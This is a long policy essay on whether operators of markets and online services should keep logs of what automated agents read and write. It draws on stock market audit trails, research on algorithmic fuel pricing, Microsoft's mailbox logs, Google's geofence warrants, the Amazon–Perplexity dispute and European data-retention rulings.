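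If 5,000 investors use the same program and it malfunctions, the exchange can find all the program's orders by their shared identifier and halt them with a "kill switch". The CAT's customer codes would show 5,000 separate customers, but not that they used the same program. An online marketplace could use the same kind of identifier to discover that many apparently independent sellers rely on one company's pricing agent.

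SEBI requires people who write their own trading programs to register a program only if it sends more than a set number of orders per second. They may share a registered program only with their immediate family.

The rules suit programs with stable logic better than agents built on language models. Brokers need the exchange's approval to modify an algorithm. If users can't see or replicate an algorithm's logic, its provider must also write a research report on it and register it again whenever the logic changes. A language-model agent would probably fall into this category. Its behaviour can change with a new instruction or an update to the underlying model, so it isn't obvious which changes would require a new registration. A marketplace might do better to label each running agent and separately log changes to its model and instructions.

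The exchange issued the labels, but brokers still had to adapt their own systems. SEBI first set a start date of 1 August 2025, then postponed it to 1 October. On 30 September, most brokers still needed more time (SEBI, 2025). SEBI let those who were ready begin the next day, gave the others a series of deadlines, and set 1 April 2026 as the date the framework would apply to every broker.

### US futures: the proposal to inspect traders' code

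The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, proposed Regulation Automated Trading in December 2015. It would have required risk controls at certain automated trading firms, the brokers that handle futures orders, and the exchanges. Some firms would have had to register with the CFTC even though they held no customers' money. They would also have had to preserve their source code and show it to the CFTC without a subpoena (a formal legal demand for evidence). Source code, like an AI agent's instructions, can be evidence of intent.

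The industry objected strongly. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) counts 54 letters in the first round of comments and 19 more, all expressing concern, after a public meeting. A revised version in November 2016 cut the three levels of controls to two and changed the source code rules, but drew similar complaints about cost and excessive detail. In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the plan. They also ruled out any future proposal to make firms disclose their source code without a subpoena.

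Heath Tarbert, the chairman, objected that the plan assumed automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. He also objected that it would have locked in controls drawn up in 2015, although trading volumes and technology had since changed a great deal. He considered the demand for source code the most serious problem, and another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, called it "likely unconstitutional". Tarbert also argued that exchanges understand the risks on their own systems best and have good reason to manage them.

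Dan Berkovitz, one of the two dissenters, accepted that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far", but thought it had identified real sources of risk and that the CFTC should still use the comments it had received. He wanted controls at several stages of an order's life, including at the trading firm. Rostin Behnam, the other dissenter, argued that opposition to a few provisions was no reason to discard the rest, especially since the 2015 commissioners had approved the proposal unanimously. He also opposed the replacement, a set of principles for exchanges, which he thought required nothing they weren't already doing.

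Behnam's main example was the Eurodollar futures market, where the volume of data reportedly rose tenfold in September and October 2019. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam approved of this, but thought that requiring controls in advance could have prevented the problem.

The CFTC adopted the principles in December 2020 by four votes to one, with Behnam dissenting, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, Berkovitz (2020) supported the final rule as "an incremental step". The principles require exchanges to have rules for preventing, detecting and mitigating disruptions caused by electronic trading, to apply controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions.

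Consumer and public-interest groups argued that an exchange's incentives differ from a public regulator's. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) replies that exchanges want reliable markets, and that the CFTC can penalise exchanges with unreasonable controls. This answer is persuasive for disruptions, which make an exchange lose business, but less so for collusion.

The episode is only limited evidence for giving operators the duty to keep records, because the CFTC was choosing who should prevent disruptions, and its principles don't require exchanges to record how one program influenced another. The episode also suggests that businesses will fight any general right to inspect their programs. The CFTC can still subpoena code, but it withdrew the proposed duty to preserve it, and a firm may have rewritten its program by the time an investigator asks. For AI agents, a duty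 to preserve instructions and disclose them only after a formal demand would avoid the most controversial part of the US plan. Some firms would probably still object, since commenters opposed the preservation duty too.

### What Germany's fuel register revealed

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the federal competition authority. Stations send each change within five minutes, and the unit passes the data to websites and apps that drivers use to compare prices. The register logs price changes from thousands of competing businesses in one place, but it doesn't record whether a person or a program chose the price.

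In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the register to study pricing software that became widely available to German stations in 2017. They first had to work out which stations had bought it, because firms rarely disclose this.

Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, explain the method in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The team looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour: how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each kind, they used a statistical test to find the week when the station's behaviour changed most clearly. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they classified the station as an adopter.

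About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when sellers' promotional material suggests that the software became widely available. This timing makes the classification more credible, but some of these stations may have changed their behaviour for other reasons, such as a new manager.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. For example, a station that bought the software because it expected more customers might have seen its margin rise anyway. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that headquarters encourage their stations to use new technology and may help pay for it. This works only if a brand's adoption affects margins through the software alone. If headquarters introduced a new pricing strategy at the same time, the estimate would include the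 effect of that strategy.

By this method, the software raised margins by about 15%, which would take a margin of 8 cents a litre to 9.2 cents. The published paper finds an increase only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors.

In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins in areas where all had adopted were almost 40% higher than in areas where none had. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% in its summary of a later talk by Ershov, so the size of the increase is less certain than the fact that margins rose.

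The stations' behaviour also fits a softening of competition. Where every station had adopted, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. If rivals match every cut at once, cutting prices wins few customers.

Clark and Ershov acknowledge that the register contained no direct evidence of an agreement between stations. It also could not show whether neighbouring stations had bought the same software, which matters because a single supplier that collects data from all its customers could coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to conduct a census of pricing software. A label on each price change, like India's, would have shown which stations used the same software, and the team would not have had to infer who had adopted it.

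Better records might still not lead to penalties. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a firm breaks no competition law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if the programs then learn to keep prices high without communicating. They discuss testing algorithms in advance and prohibiting rules that make collusion likely, which would require access to the program. A regulator would face the same dispute over confidential code that the CFTC abandoned.

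### When everyone can read the record

Publishing prices helps drivers find cheaper fuel, but it also helps stations monitor one another. Suppose a station sells 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €500. If it cuts its price by 2 cents and sells twice as fast, it earns €800 over a full day. The cut therefore earns an extra €300 if rivals take a day to match it, but only about €1 if they take five minutes. Clark and Ershov argue that public price data let algorithms monitor rivals perfectly, which would leave stations little reason to try such cuts.

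The German study can't show how much of the rise in margins was due to publishing prices, because the register covered every station, whether or not it used the software. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, comes closer to isolating that effect. Chile introduced online disclosure of petrol prices in stages, so Luco could compare stations whose prices were already online with those whose prices weren't. Disclosure raised margins by roughly a tenth on average, and by more where drivers searched less for prices.

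By contrast, *Price Transparency Against Market Power* (Montag and Winter, 2020) compared German stations with French ones and found that margins in Germany fell after the register opened. Luco's result may explain the difference, since publication can help buyers more than sellers if enough buyers use the information. The German comparison predates the widespread use of pricing software, and the balance between buyers and sellers may have changed once stations' programs could react to every published price.

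An online marketplace already displays its current prices, so publishing its log of writes would add mainly speed, completeness and history. Publishing the log of reads as well would be worse for competition. If a kettle seller could see that a rival's agent checked the seller's listing every five minutes, the seller would know that the rival could match any price cut almost at once. A public list of which sellers used the same pricing agent could also help them coordinate.

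A confidential log would give a competition authority the same evidence without making it easier for sellers to watch each other, but somebody at the authority would have to look for the problem. Assad and colleagues could investigate German fuel prices without waiting for an authority to act because the data were public. A marketplace could preserve some of that benefit by giving approved researchers access to the log or by publishing price histories after several months. Sellers couldn't use the delayed data to match a price cut, but they could still train their algorithms on it. Access for approved researchers carries less of that risk and seems better where a few sellers dominate and buyers rarely compare prices.

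## What operators gain and lose by keeping records

Stock exchanges, brokers and German petrol stations supply the records described so far because regulators require them to. The case for requiring the same of other operators depends partly on how much of the information an investigator would need is already in their logs.

### Why the operator's own reasons fall short

| Operator's purpose | What it needs to record | What an investigator might still lack |
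|---|---|---|
| Security | Logins and unusual requests | Ordinary lookups, and entries more than a few months old |
| Billing | Number of requests from each customer | Which items the customer read |
| Settling disputes | Price changes, orders and confirmations | Other sellers' lookups |
| Commercial use | Visits and sales for each listing | Which agent made each visit, and which price it received |

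The overlap is large for writes. If a kettle seller complains that the marketplace sold its stock at the wrong price, the marketplace needs the price history to answer. The overlap is smaller for reads, because a count or a monthly total is enough for most of these purposes.

Besides costing more to store, a fuller log creates risks for the operator. Intruders can steal it, and sellers who fear that it exposes their pricing plans may prefer another marketplace. In a lawsuit, the other side can usually demand any relevant records. Suppose the log shows two kettle sellers' prices rising together for eight months, and an employee reports it in writing. Buyers' lawyers could use that report to argue that the marketplace knew about the collusion and kept collecting its commission. A marketplace with no log could more easily say that it had noticed nothing.

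Most of the benefit of tracing harm goes to people other than the operator. If the two sellers sell 100,000 kettles a year at $50 instead of $35, buyers pay an extra $1.5 million. A marketplace that charges 15% commission earns an extra $225,000, as long as sales don't fall. If it spent $185,000 a year on recording every price lookup, as in the earlier estimate, it would be paying for evidence that could end that extra income.

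### Microsoft's mailbox logs

In 2023 a log of reads exposed a major espionage campaign that most of the victims had not found themselves. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government body that examined major cyber incidents and included members from industry.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations. The breach affected more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge login tokens, so Microsoft's systems accepted them as legitimate users.

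Reading an email doesn't alter it, so a log of changes would have been little help. Microsoft also had a log of mailbox access, called MailItemsAccessed, but supplied it only to customers who bought its premium audit service. The State Department was one of them, and its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched the log for suspicious access.

The staff noticed anomalies on 15 June, and the rule produced several alerts the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft confirmed the intrusion over the next ten days and identified 21 other affected organisations. All of them benefited from a log that one customer had paid for and watched. When an organisation decides whether to buy such a log, it has little reason to count the benefit to others.

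Microsoft's own records were inadequate too. The board found that the company had no logs showing how or when the hackers stole the key. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation saying that the key had leaked through a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised that it had found no such file containing the key, but didn't correct the explanation until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Even an operator with a strong interest in its own security may keep too few records, and outsiders then depend on its guesses about what happened.

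Microsoft changed its policy quickly once the intrusion became public. In July 2023, it promised customers worldwide wider security logs at no additional cost in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Relents, Offers Free Critical Logging to All 365 Customers* reports that critics had accused the company of charging a "logging tax".

The intrusion was only part of the reason for Microsoft's decision. Redmondmag's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023) quotes Jen Easterly, then director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who welcomed the decision "after working collaboratively for over a year", so CISA's efforts began long before anyone discovered the hackers. The timing suggests that persuasion was slow and that the scandal sped it up, though Microsoft may already have been close to agreeing.

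Microsoft said the new logs began to reach customers in September 2023. In a later update, it explained that standard customers had gained 30 types of log previously available only to premium customers. CISA reported that Microsoft would turn the logs on automatically for US government agencies and keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90. The exception was records of what users searched for in their email and shared files, which Microsoft left off by default but strongly recommended that customers turn on.

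The board recommended that every cloud company go further, though the recommendation wasn't binding. Under its proposed minimum standard, companies would log all access to a customer's business data, including access by their own staff. They would keep the logs for at least six months and give them to customers for free.

### What cloud databases record by default

In 2025 the main cloud database services still fell short of that standard. By default, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recorded administrative actions, such as creating or deleting a table. It recorded individual reads and writes in DynamoDB, one of its main databases, only if the customer turned on a separate type of log, which cost $0.10 per 100,000 events.

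Google Cloud also left most of its data access logs off by default, partly because they can become very large. The main exception was BigQuery, its service for analysing large datasets. Customers who turned on the other logs paid $0.50 per gibibyte to store them, after a free monthly allowance of 50 gibibytes. Customers of Microsoft's Azure SQL Database had to turn on auditing themselves and pay for the storage it used.

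A large marketplace could afford these prices. At the AWS rate, logging one event for each price check in the earlier example of 10,000 pricing agents would cost about $1,050 a year. Logging each of the 576 million prices looked up every day as a separate event would cost about $210,000 a year. Storage would cost extra. The AWS log also leaves out the response to a read, so the marketplace would have to record the price or its version number itself.

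Whether a log is on by default matters more than its price, because the customer who decides whether to turn it on may not be the one who needs it. The State Department could buy a log to protect its own mailboxes, but the traveller in the earlier booking example can't buy one for somebody else's database. A host has little reason to give away a log that some customers will pay for, unless a scandal or a regulator gives it one.

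### How Google gave up a record that police wanted

Google had the opposite experience, because its records were so useful to investigators that keeping them became a burden. Its Location History service stored detailed records of where users' phones had been if they had turned the service on. Police began to request this data through *geofence warrants*, which ask for every user whose device was in a particular area at a particular time. Tech Newsday's *Google dumps location data to reduce “geofence warrant”s* reports that Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. Apple, which didn't store such data, reported 13 in the first half of 2022.

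In a brief to the US Supreme Court, Google (2026) describes a geofence warrant that covered 489 acres of Albuquerque and more than 3,000 users, over a thousand of whom were attending a funeral service. The main suspect wasn't among the users because he had never turned on Location History. Google has objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022. The police never replied in over 2,500 of those cases. In most of the others, they agreed to narrow or withdraw the warrant, but Google sometimes had to go to court.

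In December 2023 Google announced that it would store users' location data on their phones instead of on its servers. It completed the move in July 2025, after which it could no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. Users can still back up their history to Google's servers, but Google can't read the backups.

Google's original announcement, *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps*, gives privacy and users' control over their data as the reasons for the change and doesn't mention the police. But Police Magazine's *Google to No Longer Respond to Geofence Warrants* (2023) cites a Google employee who told Forbes that the company made the change explicitly to end geofence warrants. That account is second-hand, and the two explanations are compatible.

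Privacy groups had also put pressure on Google. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked for the change for years. EPIC's *Google's Location Data Policy Update* describes a January 2024 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, in which EPIC and another group accused Google of breaking earlier promises about location data. But Witley, a Bloomberg Law reporter, found that police and others expected some crimes to take longer to solve or to remain unsolved.

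The courts might eventually have reduced the burden. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search under the Constitution when they obtain this kind of location history, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). By then Google had not held the data for almost a year.

A marketplace couldn't copy Google completely. It has to store a kettle's price to display it, so it can't move all records of writes onto sellers' machines. But it could easily stop collecting informative records of reads. For example, it could publish all its prices in one file every five minutes for every agent to download. The log would then show thousands of identical downloads, but not which rival's price an agent had used. The change might save money, and the marketplace could present it as a way to protect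 sellers' privacy.

### When the operator competes with its users

Some operators are instead tempted to collect too much data and use it for themselves. In November 2020 the European Commission accused Amazon of using independent sellers' private data to help its own retail business compete with them. The data included the number of units sellers had shipped, their revenue and the number of visits to their offers. According to the Commission's preliminary findings, Amazon's automated systems combined this data and used it to adjust the company's own offers and business decisions.

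Visits to an offer are reads, so the case suggests that a log of reads can be valuable to an operator that also sells, and that a duty to record more reads could increase its advantage over other sellers. The Commission never ruled on whether Amazon had broken the law. In December 2022 it accepted a legally binding five-year commitment from Amazon to stop using sellers' non-public data for its retail business. A similar ban in the EU's Digital Markets Act has applied to Amazon since March 2024.

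The same conflict affects agent identifiers. A marketplace's log is useful only if it shows which requests come from agents, but the marketplace can also use those labels to keep out competitors. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, involves both motives. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Perplexity failed to disclose when the assistant was shopping. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising.

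In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on how Comet, Perplexity's browser, works. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests Amazon's pages like any other browser. Its assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the hacking laws it had relied on.

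This design also makes the operator's log less informative. If the assistant doesn't identify itself, Amazon receives requests from a customer's browser and account, and may have to guess from the pattern of clicks whether a person or an agent made them.

The court also considered competition, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes its view that the ban "would impair consumer choice". But the ruling left Amazon free to set conditions for using its site. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the decision may give AI developers some protection from hacking-law claims, which makes a website's own terms more important.

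The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent can't see users' passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, a commercial objection that would apply equally to an agent that identified itself.

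Under its agreement with sellers, Amazon has also required sellers' agents since March 2026 to identify themselves and to stop using its services if told to. eBay took a stricter approach in February 2026, when it banned agents that place orders without human review unless they have its permission.

Rules like these could give investigators the labels they need, but an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. The developer of a rival shopping assistant has good reason not to identify it if doing so is likely to get it excluded. A marketplace would probably get more accurate labels if it had to admit any agent that identified itself and followed published rules, and if it applied the same rules to its own agents.

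### Four possible remedies

A legal duty to keep records is the most direct remedy. It binds even operators that profit from the harm, and no operator loses customers to a rival that promises to record less. The main objection is that it can force companies to keep dangerous data they would rather delete. A law that required companies to preserve anything useful to investigators could have stopped Google from moving its users' location history. Legislators would do better to list the records they want, such as price changes and the accounts that made them, and set a date for deletion.

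Another option is to pay operators for the record. If investigators had to pay, they would have a reason to request only the detail they needed, which is also an argument for making the SEC pay for the stock market's audit trail. Payment could also help small operators that can't afford the storage. But it doesn't remove an operator's reason to avoid evidence. In the kettle example, even if a regulator paid the full $185,000 for the log, the marketplace would still lose $225,000 a year if the log exposed the collusion. When customers pay for records, as in the Microsoft case, those who don't pay also have to rely on paying customers to notice problems.

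Legislators could instead make records a condition of immunity, so that an operator would be protected from some lawsuits over its users' conduct only if it kept an adequate log. US copyright law already offers websites a similar bargain, shielding them from damages for material that users upload if the sites remove infringing material when notified and meet certain other conditions. Conditional immunity would reverse a marketplace's incentive to stay ignorant, because a good log would reduce its legal risk instead of adding to it. However, immunity benefits only operators that would otherwise be liable. A marketplace that took no part in its sellers' collusion may face little risk of having to compensate buyers, so it would gain little. Where an operator does face a real risk of liability, immunity could leave victims without compensation if the log led to a seller that had no money or had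 disappeared.

The remaining option is for an independent record-keeper to receive a copy of each entry soon after the event. This is most attractive where the operator competes with its users, because the operator couldn't later rewrite the evidence. The record-keeper could also hold the more detailed log of reads and refuse to let the operator's retail staff use it. But it could store only what the operator sent, and it would be another target for hackers.

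An auditor could detect some missing entries by opening ordinary seller accounts, changing some prices, looking up others and checking whether every action appeared in the log. This would catch an operator that routinely dropped entries, but not one that omitted only its own agents' actions. To detect those omissions, the auditor would also need to watch the public listings and compare each price change with the log.

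## Privacy, secrecy and security of the records

An independent record-keeper might stop a marketplace from misusing its sellers' data, but it would still hold a detailed history of thousands of people and businesses, nearly all of them not suspected of any wrongdoing. Opponents of comprehensive records object to that history existing, whoever keeps it.

Lawyers from the New Civil Liberties Alliance brought a lawsuit against the CAT, the US stock market's audit trail. The group's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) calls the CAT a "panopticon", after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell, and objects to what it calls a "seize-first, search-later" scheme. In an ordinary investigation, officials suspect somebody before they ask for that person's records, but with a comprehensive record they collect everyone's data in advance and decide later whom to look at.

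Opponents also expect the records to be used for more and more purposes. A marketplace might start a log to detect collusion, and tax inspectors, divorce lawyers and immigration officers might then ask for it. Each new use would take little extra work because the data would already exist. The CAT's rules bar commercial use and use by private litigants, but in its April 2026 consultation the SEC asked whether to strengthen them. It also asked what would stop an official from monitoring someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

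A central record also lets an intruder get more from a single break-in, as when Moltbook left 1.5 million login tokens exposed. A government that wanted a list of everyone who had read about a certain subject would also need to demand it from only one place.

The severity of these dangers depends on what the record contains. A stolen list of kettle prices would harm hardly anyone, because the marketplace had already made those prices public.

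### Why reads reveal more than writes

Recording an agent's reads as well as its writes may reveal what a person is only considering, in addition to what they have decided to do. Someone who looks up bankruptcy lawyers, the early signs of Parkinson's disease or job openings at a competitor may never act on what they find.

Julie Cohen, an American legal scholar, made the classic argument for protecting anonymous reading in *A Right to Read Anonymously* (1996). Publishers were then planning software that would control the copying of digital works and could also report who read what. Cohen argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech should cover reading anonymously, because reading is so closely connected with forming and expressing opinions. People who know that someone is recording their choices may avoid controversial material. This harm is hard to measure because it consists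 of things people didn't read. Cohen concluded that the law shouldn't punish readers who disable such monitoring to stay anonymous.

Nearly every US state has a law that protects library records for similar reasons. Under New York's law, any record that identifies a library's users is confidential. The library may disclose it only with the user's consent, under a subpoena or court order, where another law requires it, or as needed to run the library. Many libraries also delete the link between a borrower and a book once the book is returned.

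Businesses have a weaker interest of the same kind. If a kettle seller's agent starts checking 300 toaster listings a day, a log of what the agent reads shows the seller's plan to enter that market weeks before it lists a toaster. The CAT doesn't record reads, but it does record cancelled orders, which also reveal trades that an investor planned and then dropped.

### An agent looking for medical or legal help

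Defenders of logging can reply that Cohen's argument is about people. An agent can't feel embarrassed, and it won't avoid a controversial page because somebody is watching. On this view, an agent has no privacy of its own, and a log of its requests is only technical data. That is reasonable for the kettle sellers' agents, whose logs may contain their owners' trade secrets but little about their private lives.

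Suppose a woman asks her agent whether her medication is safe in early pregnancy, and whether her employer could dismiss her. Within two minutes, the agent searches a drug database, checks three clinics for free appointments and opens a dozen pages on employment law. She books nothing, so the agent writes nothing to these systems. But the operators' logs could still show what she wanted to know, possibly before she has told her family.

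Agent identifiers make this exposure worse. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying every agent to its owner's verified legal identity, whereas a person who opens the same pages in a browser may leave only a network address. If the agent used the same identifier on every site, anyone with both sites' logs could also link the drug search to the legal search, even if different companies ran the sites.

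The agent may also search more widely than its owner would. It might look up miscarriage or abortion because the subject seemed relevant, even though she never asked about it. A single lookup by the agent is therefore weaker evidence of her interests than one she made herself, but someone reading the log may not allow for that.

Agents have no privacy, but logging what they read still raises privacy concerns, because the log exposes the person whose question the agent is trying to answer. An operator often can't tell whose question is behind a request, but it knows what its service is for. So legislators could require less recording of reads on a medical or legal site than on a wholesale market. This would work less well for a general marketplace, which may sell both kettles and pregnancy tests.

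### What European judges allowed governments to collect

European courts have considered the objection to advance collection in most detail, in cases about telephone and internet records. In 2006 the EU required telecoms companies to keep data on everyone's communications for six months to two years. The data covered who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, struck the law down.

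The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data could help. But it held that keeping the data interfered with people's rights even before anyone looked at it, and that the law went further than necessary. The law covered practically the whole European population, including people with no connection to crime, and made no exception for communications protected by professional secrecy, such as those between a lawyer and a client. It set no objective limits on who could use the data and didn't require prior approval from a court or independent body. It didn't match the storage period to the usefulness of each kind of data.

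Several governments kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court ruled that EU law also forbids these if they require general and indiscriminate retention, but allows targeted retention to fight serious crime. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) set out more exceptions. A government facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable may order general retention for a limited period, subject to review by a court or independent body. To fight serious crime, it may require companies to keep data on particular groups or places, or the network addresses from which people connect. It may also order a company to preserve data the company already holds (a "quick freeze").

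In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court found Germany's general retention rules unlawful even though they required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and other traffic data for ten. A few weeks of such data can still reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships.

In 2024, in a second *La Quadrature du Net* case, the court became more permissive about network addresses. The case involved a French authority that traces people who share copyrighted files. The court allowed general retention of network addresses even for ordinary offences, as long as companies keep them strictly separate from other data so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. Supporters can call this a careful safeguard. Opponents see it as confirmation that retained records get put to more and more uses, since the 2006 law was meant for serious crime and this case was about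 file sharing.

In 2025 the European Commission began assessing whether new EU-wide retention rules were needed, and included that work in a June roadmap on police access to data.

The rulings are more relevant to a law that would make every operator keep a log than to what a marketplace may record for its own business, which they don't directly settle. The 2020 decision applied the ban on general retention to companies that host online services as well as to telecoms companies. A law that made operators keep every identified read by every agent would therefore be at serious legal risk in the EU. A duty to keep records of businesses' price changes would be much easier to defend, because it would cover a narrow activity and the records would reveal little about anyone's private life.

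### The constitutional challenge to the CAT

In the United States, two investors and the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, sued the SEC in April 2024 in a case now called *Davidson v. Atkins*. The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues that the CAT seizes private financial data without due process, in breach of the Fourth and Fifth Amendments. The Alliance also argues that investors have a First Amendment right not to tell the government how they invest or donate their shares, and that Congress never authorised the database.

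The SEC (2024) replied that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court, 12 years too late and without showing an injury, and that securities law gave it the authority it needed. The defendants also pointed out that brokers and exchanges had collected such information for years under older rules.

In its *Order Denying Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas refused to halt the CAT while the case continued. Judge Alan Albright thought several of the plaintiffs' arguments had a "substantial likelihood of success on the merits". He accepted that compliance costs could do irreparable harm, but considered the threat of a future data breach too speculative to count. He denied the injunction because regulators had no backup, and if the CAT stopped they would have no record of the orders placed until somebody built a replacement. So an audit trail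 can become hard to remove before any court has decided whether it is lawful.

The court paused the case until 15 January 2026 so that the SEC could review the CAT, though firms still had to report their orders, as Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action but Reporting Must Continue* explains. The SEC obtained a second six-month pause and in July 2026 asked for a third, which the plaintiffs opposed. Albright was due to leave the bench at the end of August and hand his pending cases to colleagues, according to Bloomberg Government's *Albright Leaves Hundreds of Cases for Busy Colleagues to Finish* (2026).

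The plaintiffs now rely partly on *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision that police conduct a search when they obtain phone location records from Google. An earlier case had covered days or months of location data, while *Chatrie* involved only a few hours, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes. That helps the plaintiffs, because it suggests that people can have a right to privacy even in small amounts of data held by a company. But the court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. The SEC can also cite *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his bank's records, because share orders resemble bank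 records more than location records.

The SEC's plan to take over the CAT could strengthen the privacy objection, because a government agency would then control the data instead of an industry-owned company. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) expects the transition to last until late 2027. Hill and Wagner (2026), two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee, suggested that the SEC consider "more limited surveillance approaches".

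### How a regulator now finds a name

The SEC has removed most of the personal details from the CAT. Its original design included social security numbers, but in March 2020 the SEC let the operators stop collecting them and distinguish customers by a code instead. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) describes how a broker converts a customer's social security or tax number into a second value and sends only that value to a separate part of the CAT. The CAT then converts it into the customer's code, which the broker never sees. Two brokers with the same customer start from the same number, so the CAT produces the same code for both.

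In February 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most US individuals. On 13 January 2026 it extended this to everyone, including foreign investors and companies, and removed employers' tax numbers as well. It also approved deleting the details already in the database. The operators expected to save $7 million to $9 million a year, after spending about $5 million on the change.

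Suppose a regulator finds one customer code behind both halves of a suspected spoofing scheme. The CAT lists the account labels that each broker uses for that customer. The regulator sends one of these labels to the broker in a blue-sheet request for the customer's name. Brokers typically have 10 business days to answer. Previously, the regulator could have looked up the name immediately. SEC staff say the delay can be material but generally doesn't impede an investigation much.

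The SEC concedes that regulators can also no longer narrow a search by name or address, for example to see whether several people at an executive's address bought shares before a takeover, and that some checks may become too laborious to continue. A foreign investor with identity documents from two governments could use a different one at each broker and receive two codes, and the names and addresses that would have exposed the duplication have been removed.

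With the change, regulators also go back to a less secure system. One industry group told the SEC that a single blue-sheet response could contain hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers, each linked to particular trades. FINRA has been considering a replacement that would let regulators request details only for specified accounts. For now, part of the risk has moved from the central database to the files that brokers send.

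### What each safeguard costs an investigator

Coded identifiers hinder tracing the least. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, defends the CAT with a case in which an asset manager's employee told an outside trader about large trades in advance. The trader dealt in the same securities on the same day, and the scheme made at least $47 million. Regulators can detect such a pattern from coded records because the evidence is in the timing of the trades, and they need the name only afterwards. Codes mainly make it slower to identify people and harder to find connections between them. They also make it harder to trace activity across operators if each marketplace issues its own codes.

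But codes protect people less than they appear to. The same industry group warned the SEC that a thief who obtained the intermediate values could convert all billion possible social security numbers and look for matches. The operators answer that they keep these values in an isolated database and can't discard them, because the system would then give a returning customer a new code each time. SIFMA was also concerned that once a regulator knows who is behind a code, it can follow that person's trading indefinitely. Officials who have someone's social security number can also use it to find that person's code.

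The pattern of an agent's reads can identify someone even when the records use codes instead of names. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from searches that included her surname and her town. An operator could make this harder by giving each agent a new code every month, but then an investigator couldn't follow one agent through a price rise that lasted eight months.

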